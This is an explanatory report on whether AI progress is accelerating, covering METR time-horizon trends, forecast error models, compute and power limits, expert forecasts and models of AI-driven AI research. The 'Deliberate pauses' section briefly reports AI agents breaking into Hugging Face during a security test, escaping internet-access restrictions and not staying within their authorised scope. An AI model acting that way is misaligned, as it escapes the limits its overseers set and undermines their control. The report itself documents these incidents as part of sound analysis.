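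*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the doubling time, but one that grows with task length would. That could have happened if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, and the reanalysis had no data to check this.

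### The choice of scale

The index and the horizon mostly measure the same progress, though the index rises in a straight line and the horizon grows exponentially. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), gives a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 8 points a year is a doubling every 7.5 months and 15 points a year is a doubling every four months, which is very close to what METR measured.

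AI has advanced at a constant pace since 2024 if progress is measured in index points, but in ever larger steps if it is measured in hours. Percentage growth is meaningful for hours, because zero hours is a real zero. It has no meaning for the index, whose zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink all the percentages without changing anything about the models.

Raw test scores add a third shape, an S-curve. In the model that Epoch AI uses for some of its indices, the probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))), where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose *a* is 1 and ability rises by one unit every six months, starting four units below the difficulty of a typical question. The scores are then 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and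 98%. Although ability rises at a constant pace, the first two years alone would suggest that AI more than doubles its score every six months on average, and the last year alone would suggest that progress has nearly stopped.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) puts the time horizon on a logarithmic scale, where only an upward bend counts as acceleration. For each of four measures of ability, it fits eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, and tests how well each curve predicts later results. Three of the measures show acceleration. A pair of straight lines describes these three best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones.

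A fit with two straight lines implies that the rate of progress rose once and then stayed constant, which would not support a forecast of continued acceleration over the next ten years. But several curves with continuing acceleration predicted almost as well, and Epoch AI says it can't pin down the growth rate. These models are hard to distinguish using three years of data, yet their projections for 2036 differ widely.

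The speed-up may also be narrower than it looks. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers can therefore use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts huge numbers of practice problems and learns from automatic marking. The fourth measure tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, with only five attempts and no outside tools. It shows no acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

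### Readings since October 2026

The newest evidence for acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week investigation that included results for models Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the current speed-up to AI assistance with the research, and is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause.

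The evidence that the whole industry has doubled its pace is weaker. Such a doubling would be the second acceleration in three years and would make the forecast much stronger. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Naam points out that much of Anthropic's rise came from catching up with the leaders. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) notes METR's warning that the rate in 2023–2025 may have been unusually low, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration.

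The best public score across all companies is still rising at about the same rate as it has since 2024. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders can't check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The case for a second acceleration is therefore credible for Anthropic, but it is unproven for the field as a whole.

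METR also replaced its overstretched test in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new evaluations, which include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models did worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

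Naam mainly argues that the benchmark trend is a poor guide to real work. He calculates from data OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam's figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because he adjusted for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

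A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if real-work horizons doubled every four months, they would reach today's benchmark level in 20 months. Over ten years, that delay matters little compared with the growth rate. Naam finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. But four months is a short period, and staff probably delegate harder work as models improve, which would hold down the measured success rate.

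### Ten years of doublings

The table shows the time horizon in 2036 under each published doubling time, assuming a time horizon of 16 hours in 2026 and a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Doublings in ten years | Length of task in 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | 17 | About 1,200 work-years |
| 4 months | 30 | More than 8 million work-years |
| 89 days | 41 | About 18 billion work-years |

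Lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven makes the result roughly 7,400 times smaller. The last row equals about five years of work by everyone now employed on Earth. All three doubling times come from fits to the same kind of data, so the result depends almost entirely on which years the forecaster fits.

The measure also stops making sense for very long tasks. METR's method requires timing a person on the task, or at least an informed estimate of how long one would take. Nobody can time a person on a task of 1,200 years. Large organisations do projects of that size by dividing them up, and much of the effort goes into coordination and working out what to do next. A very large number for 2036 could mean that AI will do such projects, or only that the units no longer correspond to anything.

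Extrapolations like this have been wrong before. Shaken by the dynamo in 1900, the historian Henry Adams went on to propose a "Law of Acceleration" based on his estimate that world coal output doubled every ten years. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts his prediction that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. At the rate Adams estimated, coal output would have grown nearly 6,000-fold in the 125 years after 1900, but it actually grew roughly tenfold.

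### How forecast errors grow

Extrapolation is still useful if the forecaster knows how wrong it is likely to be. J. Doyne Farmer, a co-author of the study of 62 technologies, worked this out with François Lafond in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, *y*, as a random walk with a trend:

*y*(*t*+1) = *y*(*t*) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Each year the technology improves by a constant amount *μ* plus a random shock *n*, whose typical size is *K*. The forecaster doesn't know *μ* and has to estimate it from the last *m* years. For a forecast *τ* years ahead, the variance of the error is

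*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* term comes from future shocks, which accumulate year by year. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from error in the estimated trend. That error recurs every year, so its effect on the forecast grows in proportion to the horizon, and the variance it adds grows with the square of the horizon. When the horizon is longer than the period the data cover, error in the trend adds more variance than future shocks do.

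Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies by making forecasts from past data and comparing them with later costs. The spread of the errors roughly matched the prediction once Farmer and Lafond allowed part of each year's shock to carry over into the next. This carryover widens the forecast range further.

No one has fifty years of data on language models. With six years of data, the typical error is 1.1 times *K* for a forecast one year ahead and 5.2 times *K* for ten years. Applying this to the time horizon goes beyond what Farmer and Lafond tested, but it gives a sense of how large the error could be. If growth typically varies by one doubling from year to year, the ten-year forecast has a standard error of about five doublings, or a factor of 36 in either direction. The forecast of 1,200 work-years in the first row of the table then becomes a range from about 30 to 40,000,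 with roughly a one-in-three chance that the actual figure falls outside it.

Using only the most recent two years of data would capture the change of pace in 2024, but it would raise the standard error to nearly eight doublings, a factor of more than 200. The true uncertainty is even larger, because the formula assumes that the underlying trend never changes, and the horizon's trend did change in 2024.

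### Ceilings that leave no trace

The formula also leaves out ceilings. On a logistic curve with ceiling *L* and initial growth rate *r*, the growth rate at level *y* is *r* × (1 − *y*/*L*). At 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is only 1% below *r*.

If something about current methods will stop them from ever handling tasks longer than one work-year, or 2,000 hours, that ceiling would have slowed growth by just 0.8% at a horizon of 16 hours. No existing measurement could detect this. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, for example, runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Yet with a doubling time of four months, the growth rate would fall to half its original value in about 28 months. A good fit to an exponential today is therefore not evidence for or against a ceiling that would limit growth for most of the coming decade.

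The switch from ordinary to reasoning models in 2024 fits Kurzweil's account of successive S-curves fairly well, but it is only one example, and developers can't choose when the next switch will happen.

### Compute, capital, power, chips and data

The resources behind this growth are a better place to look for a ceiling. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Chip performance per dollar improved by only about a third a year, so most of the growth came from higher spending. If compute grew fourfold a year for another ten years, training a leading model would take about a million times as much as it does today.

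Companies can't keep raising their spending at the current rate for a decade. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. AI accounts for most of the increase, though some of the spending goes to other things. At 77% growth a year, the four companies would be spending 5% of today's world output by about 2030 and all of it by 2035. AI companies' revenue will also have to grow enough for investors to keep funding them.

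Growth in electricity use would also be hard to sustain for ten years. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. The power needed to train a leading model had been doubling every year. If the largest site's power use doubled every year for ten years, it would reach about 970 gigawatts, twice the average electricity consumption of the United States. Companies can postpone the problem by splitting training between sites and building their own gas plants, but turbines, transformers and grid connections still take years to deliver.

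AI chip production has grown quickly so far. Nvidia, the main supplier, had revenue of $96.2 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026, double that of a year earlier. Part of such growth can come from using a larger share of existing advanced chip and memory capacity for AI. Once AI uses most of that capacity, further growth requires new factories, which are slow to build and depend on a few equipment makers.

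Data are harder to assess. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and expected developers to have used all of it between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning has since reduced the dependence on such text, but it may also have provided a temporary boost. Developers could increase its compute much faster than their total compute budget while it was a small part of that budget, but once it becomes a large part, it can grow only as fast as the total.

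None of this implies a slowdown next year. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI concluded that by 2030 developers could probably train a model with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, with power as the tightest constraint. METR saw no sign at Anthropic of serious bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, though Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion and changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation. Neither finding settles what happens in the first half of the 2030s, when growth in spending and power becomes hardest to sustain.

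AI could keep improving even if spending levels off. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Assuming progress depends on both compute and methods, growth would still be exponential if spending stopped growing in 2030 while chips and methods improved at their old rates. The growth rate would fall by about half, so a four-month doubling time would become nearly eight months, and the time horizon for 2036 would be roughly 20,000 work-years instead of 8 million.

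Methods might not keep improving at their old rate either, since researchers need compute to test ideas. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the recent acceleration. If they are right, slower growth in inputs should reverse much of that acceleration.

### Deliberate pauses

Developers can also choose to slow down, and in 2026 some did. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access,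 and the company said it would pause training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. METR was at Anthropic when the essay appeared, and the doubled pace it measured contrasted awkwardly with Amodei's call. ETV Bharat put this contrast in its headline, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating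 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic finished training at least one more unreleased model in September or October.

Short pauses hardly affect a ten-year forecast. A two-week pause is about an eighth of a four-month doubling time. Even if every developer stopped for six months and then resumed at the old rate, the time horizon in 2036 would be only 2.8 times shorter, which is small next to the 7,400-fold difference between the four-month and seven-month trends. If one company stops while its rivals continue, the pause may not delay the best available model at all. A lasting agreement to limit the growth of training compute would matter far more, because it would change the doubling time. The commitments so far are voluntary, and none sets such a limit.

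### What forecasters expect

Forecasters usually predict when AI will reach some level, not how fast it will be improving, so their dates are only indirect evidence about acceleration. If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow from 16 hours to a full work-year in a little over two years. Even an early date can therefore be consistent with steady exponential growth.

The definitions also vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good forecasting records), asked in spring 2026 about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has two questions about general AI, one using a weaker definition and the other a stronger one. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at the main machine-learning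 conferences.

| Forecast | Made in | What has to happen | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus, weaker question | July 2026 | One system passes a set of mostly language and reasoning tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, stronger question | July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including a robotics task | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI beats top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
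| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The two AI Impacts dates come from the same survey but are 69 years apart. The later one also requires the economy to put the machines to use, so some of the gap reflects how long respondents expect adoption to take. But Sarma and colleagues report that rewording the same definition can move the answer by ten to fifteen years, which suggests that many respondents don't have a settled forecast.

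The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small group whose scenario *AI 2027* (2025) described AI systems taking over AI research and quickly becoming superhuman. In late 2025 its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his estimate back to around 2030, but he returned to 2027 after METR's findings at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi), takes the possibility of fully automated AI research in 2027 seriously but puts the chance somewhat below 50%. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic investigation, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, though she calls this a naive extrapolation. As Mother Jones notes,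 many of the premises behind such forecasts are hotly contested, and most people in the same circle expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI experts put it at 8.6%. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced that result in July 2025. The median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2061 in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, 2060 in its 2022 survey and 2047 in its 2023 survey. Metaculus's forecast dates were once about fifty years away and are now within a decade.

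When forecasters keep revising in the same direction, they are probably reacting too slowly, because a good forecast should be as likely to move later as earlier. Over a longer period, forecasts have been both too early and too late. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a person can do. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts against which to measure forecasters' accuracy, so a good record on benchmark questions may not carry over to AGI.

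*AI 2027* shows how hard it can be to score a forecast, even during the period it covers. Mowshowitz reads METR's report as putting AI research several months ahead of the scenario. But Naam compares the scenario's task lengths with real work inside AI companies and finds the scenario's lengths more than 100 times too long.

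## AI systems doing AI research

One argument for acceleration is that AI systems already do part of the work of improving AI. Better systems could speed up this work and so lead to still better systems, much as larger populations once produced the ideas that fed still larger ones. The British mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965. He wrote that a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity would also outdo them at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

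Automating AI research will not necessarily accelerate progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that even fully automated research may fail to set off an explosion, because software gets harder to improve as the easy ideas run out. Progress will accelerate only if automation speeds up research more than this growing difficulty slows it down.

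### The growth equation

Most recent models of the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for technology in general. Applied to AI, it reads

*g* = *k* × *R*^*λ* × *S*^(−*β*)

*S* is the level of AI software, meaning the performance developers get from a given amount of computing. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given level of performance, *S* doubles. By one simple measure, the compute needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2, *S* rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. *g* is the growth rate of *S*, *R* is research effort, and *k* is a constant.

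The exponent *λ* (lambda) describes how much extra research effort raises the growth rate. If it were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate. It is usually lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps can't start until others finish. The exponent *β* (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, the effect that Bloom and colleagues measured in computer chips. If *β* is 0.5, the same effort produces half the growth rate once software is four times as good.

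As long as people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies add staff and equipment. If *R* grows at a constant rate *n*, software growth settles into an ordinary exponential with rate *λn*/*β*, at which the extra effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *S*. Writing *R* = *cS*, with *c* a constant, gives

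*g* = *k* × *c*^*λ* × *S*^(*λ* − *β*)

If *λ* is greater than *β*, the growth rate rises as software improves, which is acceleration in the strict sense. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If *λ* is smaller, software keeps improving but its growth rate falls. The table shows how long each doubling takes if *λ* is 0.6 and the first doubling takes eight months.

| *β* | Ratio *λ*/*β* | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
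| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 8 months | 4.6 months | 2.3 months |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 8 months | 10.6 months | 14.9 months |

In the first row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a little over five years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The equation only has to describe progress well for a while. He also notes that it models an efficiency explosion, in which AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. If they also became cleverer, progress could be faster, so he treats the model as something of a lower bound.

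### Estimates of the ratio

Growth settles at a steady rate of *g* = *λn*/*β*, so the ratio *λ*/*β* equals *g*/*n*, the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Researchers can therefore estimate this ratio from past data, before AI has taken over any research. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples each year and that research effort, based on staff numbers and chips, also triples. The ratio is then 1, the threshold between acceleration and slowdown.

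This estimate is less informative than it looks because its inputs are uncertain. Published estimates of software progress range from 2.5-fold a year, for the main training stage of leading models, to tenfold, for all methods together. If research effort triples each year, the lower figure gives a ratio of 0.8 and the higher gives 2.1. The growth of research effort is at least as uncertain, because companies don't publish how they divide their research budgets among people, experiments and AI agents.

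*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher estimate. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The paper relies on a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If the ratio stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else limited progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

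In a 2025 report for the Oxford research group Forethought, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for this ratio, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They concluded that full automation would probably compress more than three years of progress into one, but was unlikely to compress more than ten. Acceleration would continue only while the ratio stayed above 1, so their range includes values at which it would die out and values at which progress would become explosive. Historical data can't show how the ratio would change after hundreds of further improvements.

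### The work that AI doesn't speed up

The condition *λ* > *β* applies in this form only when AI does all the research. Until then, the parts left to people slow down the rest.

Suppose AI speeds up 80% of research work tenfold and leaves the other 20% unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 20 + 80/10 = 28 days, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up cannot exceed five.

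Further increases in AI's speed therefore save less and less time, and at this stage widening the range of tasks it can do matters more. If AI does the same 80% of the work a hundred times as fast instead of ten, the project takes 20.8 days instead of 28. If the speed-up stays tenfold but also covers half of the remaining work, the project takes 19 days.

A fivefold rise in research speed would still be an enormous change, but progress wouldn't keep accelerating. In the growth equation, if *λ* is 0.6, five times the effort multiplies software growth by about 2.6 at first. Diminishing returns then erode the gain unless effort keeps growing faster than before. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". One of their examples is the efficiency of kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on chips. If kernels already use half of a chip's capacity,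 perfect ones would only double its output.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves algorithms to a robot that helps with a harvest. Several researchers have observed that agents contribute to frontier research but pick only the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easiest discoveries. If so, an early burst of AI discoveries would be a poor guide to later ones.

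The calculation assumes that researchers keep working the same way. When one kind of work becomes easy, they can do much more of it and less of something else, for example by replacing a few carefully chosen experiments with a large automatic search. AI may also take over the remaining tasks one by one, so the 20% keeps shrinking. Davidson and three economists studied a combined model of software and hardware research and found that automating both fast enough could in principle produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks. As Chan and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will matter.

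### Computing power for experiments

The most disputed bottleneck is computing power. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and an AI system that thinks faster than they do would still have to wait for training runs to finish. By one estimate, 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and other training that fed no public product directly, and the rest went into final training runs.

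MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will supply more than enough cognitive labour to overcome such limits. They estimate that human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast. Training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, better algorithms add a factor of three, and improvements after the main training stage add perhaps another factor of three. Once AI research labour rivals the human total, they expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

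They expect the largest gains in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, such as particle physics. They put computer science in the first group, but much AI research now resembles the second, because testing a method at full scale takes months on some of the most expensive machines ever built. Part of the growth they estimate comes from more chips. If training compute stopped growing, the combined growth factor would fall from about 40 a year to 9. That 9 is the product of two factors of three, one of which is an informal estimate by Anthropic.

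Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on AI forecasts at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, base their argument on computing power. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Besiroglu said that the compute used for the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) since 2012, and that a major new ability, such as fluent language or abstract reasoning, had arrived roughly once every three orders of magnitude. He thought that perhaps three or four more remained before data centres and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output. That would leave room for only one more such advance before compute growth has to slow, and both men thought that AI needed several.

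Patel objected that once a good language model existed, adding reasoning took only perhaps 1% more compute. Besiroglu replied that it took so little only because of what developers had already built, and that someone trying it in 2015 would have found it insurmountable. The reply is fair, but three or four past advances are weak evidence about how many more AI needs, or how much each will require. Both men expect explosive economic growth eventually. But Besiroglu argues that "intelligence explosion" describes the change as badly as "horsepower explosion" would describe the industrial revolution, which also depended on changes in farming, transport, law and finance.

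Davidson answered the compute objection in a 2025 essay. He argued that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, and that abundant AI researchers could plan each experiment more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small models. He also noted that leading models have grown so quickly that developers can run fewer near-full-scale experiments than they once could, yet algorithms have kept improving. If such experiments were the main constraint, he argued, progress should already have slowed.

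A study by Gundlach and colleagues found that better algorithms help large models much more than small ones, with an estimated yearly gain of 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues show how compute could limit the gains from better algorithms, using an extreme case in which capability equals the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* further has no effect unless *T* also increases. Incentives may also help explain why algorithmic gains have been larger at scale. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they had little reason to look for methods that work without it.

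Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to determine whether more researchers can make up for limited computing power, using data on staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their result depends on what counts as an experiment. If experiments of any size are equally useful, researchers and compute can replace each other, and existing chips could be enough for a huge AI workforce. If experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the two are complements, and extra researchers soon lack the compute to run experiments. Chan and colleagues conclude that a software-driven explosion is impossible in the second case, and that the evidence doesn't show which case is real.

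Time would also limit I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, even with unlimited chips. In Ord's simplest example, computer speed doubles after two years, again after one more year, again after another six months, and becomes infinite after four years in total. It becomes infinite only because each round takes half as long as the last. Ord proves that if rounds can't get shorter than some fixed minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it never reaches infinity in a finite time. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If every round needed a new training run of that length, at most about 40 rounds would fit in ten years. Developers can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, though it is unclear how much they can improve it this way.

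### Trials of developer speed

Claims about how much AI speeds up research mostly come from asking people who use it. METR's 2025 randomised trial is the main reason to distrust their answers. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of about five years. METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools for each task, and the developers recorded how long each one took.

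The developers in the trial took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of the time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. The trial shows little about other programmers, because these developers knew their large projects unusually well and needed less help than most. It shows even less about current tools, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. But the gap between perceived and measured time is a reason for caution about every later survey.

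METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. In February 2026 it reported that developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers about 4% less, though the uncertainty ranges for both groups included zero. As the tools spread, many developers had become unwilling to work without AI, which made it hard to find people for the comparison group. Some also held back the tasks for which they most wanted AI. METR therefore considered the results unreliable, thought the true benefit was probably larger, and began redesigning the experiment.

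METR avoided this problem in a May 2026 survey by asking technical workers to estimate the gain themselves, and they put it at 1.4 to 2 times. These self-estimates have the weakness that the first trial exposed. Automatic tests can also overstate how useful AI is. In March 2026, METR researchers reported that many code changes that pass a standard benchmark's tests would not be good enough for the real project.

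The trials suggest that AI tools went from slowing programmers down in early 2025 to speeding them up somewhat by early 2026, but the size of the speedup is unclear. The trials measured only programming on existing projects, which is one part of AI research. No published randomised trial covers the whole path from a research idea to a better model.

### What the laboratories report

The most striking figures come from AI companies' reports about themselves, as does every figure in the table. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that people at the company copied short pieces of code out of a chatbot in 2023, and that by 2025–26 agents were writing and editing whole files. OpenAI has published similar measurements, including a chart of spending on coding agents that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) described on his blog.

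| Measure | Change | Company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of approved code written by AI | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Up roughly eightfold from 2024 to mid-2026 | Anthropic |
| How often Claude's research decisions beat a human researcher's | From 50% for models released in 2025 to 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |
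| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | About fourfold in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of research and development that Claude leads | From under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August | Anthropic |
| Share of research compute used by internal coding agents | Up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Daily spending on agents by the median researcher | From near $0 in February 2026 to about $600 in late August | OpenAI |

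None of these figures measures how fast AI is improving. Lines of code are a notoriously bad measure of a programmer's output, and agents write a great many of them. Spending $600 a day shows that researchers find the agents useful, but it measures what the agents cost rather than what they accomplish. Willison's best guess is that the steep rise in late July happened because staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

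Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which supplies the 26% figure, comes closest to measuring the input required by the growth equation. It counts work that Claude does with only high-level human supervision, although Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. If that 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would go 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with much of the other 74%, so the total effect could be larger, but the index doesn't show by how much. The share rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, and could soon reach the range where the remaining human work is the main limit.

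Anthropic found that its pace of progress had not undergone a sustained doubling. METR later estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up at the company. These findings are closer than they sound, because METR's estimate is consistent with slightly less than a doubling as well as with considerably more, and a recent rise may not last. METR's estimate is more valuable evidence because outsiders produced it.

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. The company based this claim on its own measurements. Help Net Security, a trade publication, reported that over half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 also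 failed some research debugging problems that experienced staff can solve in hours or days.

Naam was much more sceptical about OpenAI's September figures. He saw no clear improvement over time on the company's real research tasks. Even if staff were giving the AI harder work, his reading undercuts the claim that benchmark scores or spending on AI show that research is getting faster.

### How strong the loop is now

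Cunningham and colleagues use these figures to build a test of whether AI progress would accelerate even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed. With their ratio of 1, the loop sustains itself only if each doubling of software at least doubles research effort. A doubling of software corresponds to about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each extra point has to raise research productivity by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

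To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Evidence for any speed-up was inconclusive then, and METR's trial suggested a slowdown. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at fourfold. Even if that were accurate, it would be only 9% per point, and reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold speed-up over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops appear to be strengthening.

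The fourfold figure is almost certainly too high, because it comes from a survey and because a gain in engineering speed overstates the gain in research, which also needs computing power. The effect would be about 4% a point at a twofold speed-up, the top of METR's survey range.

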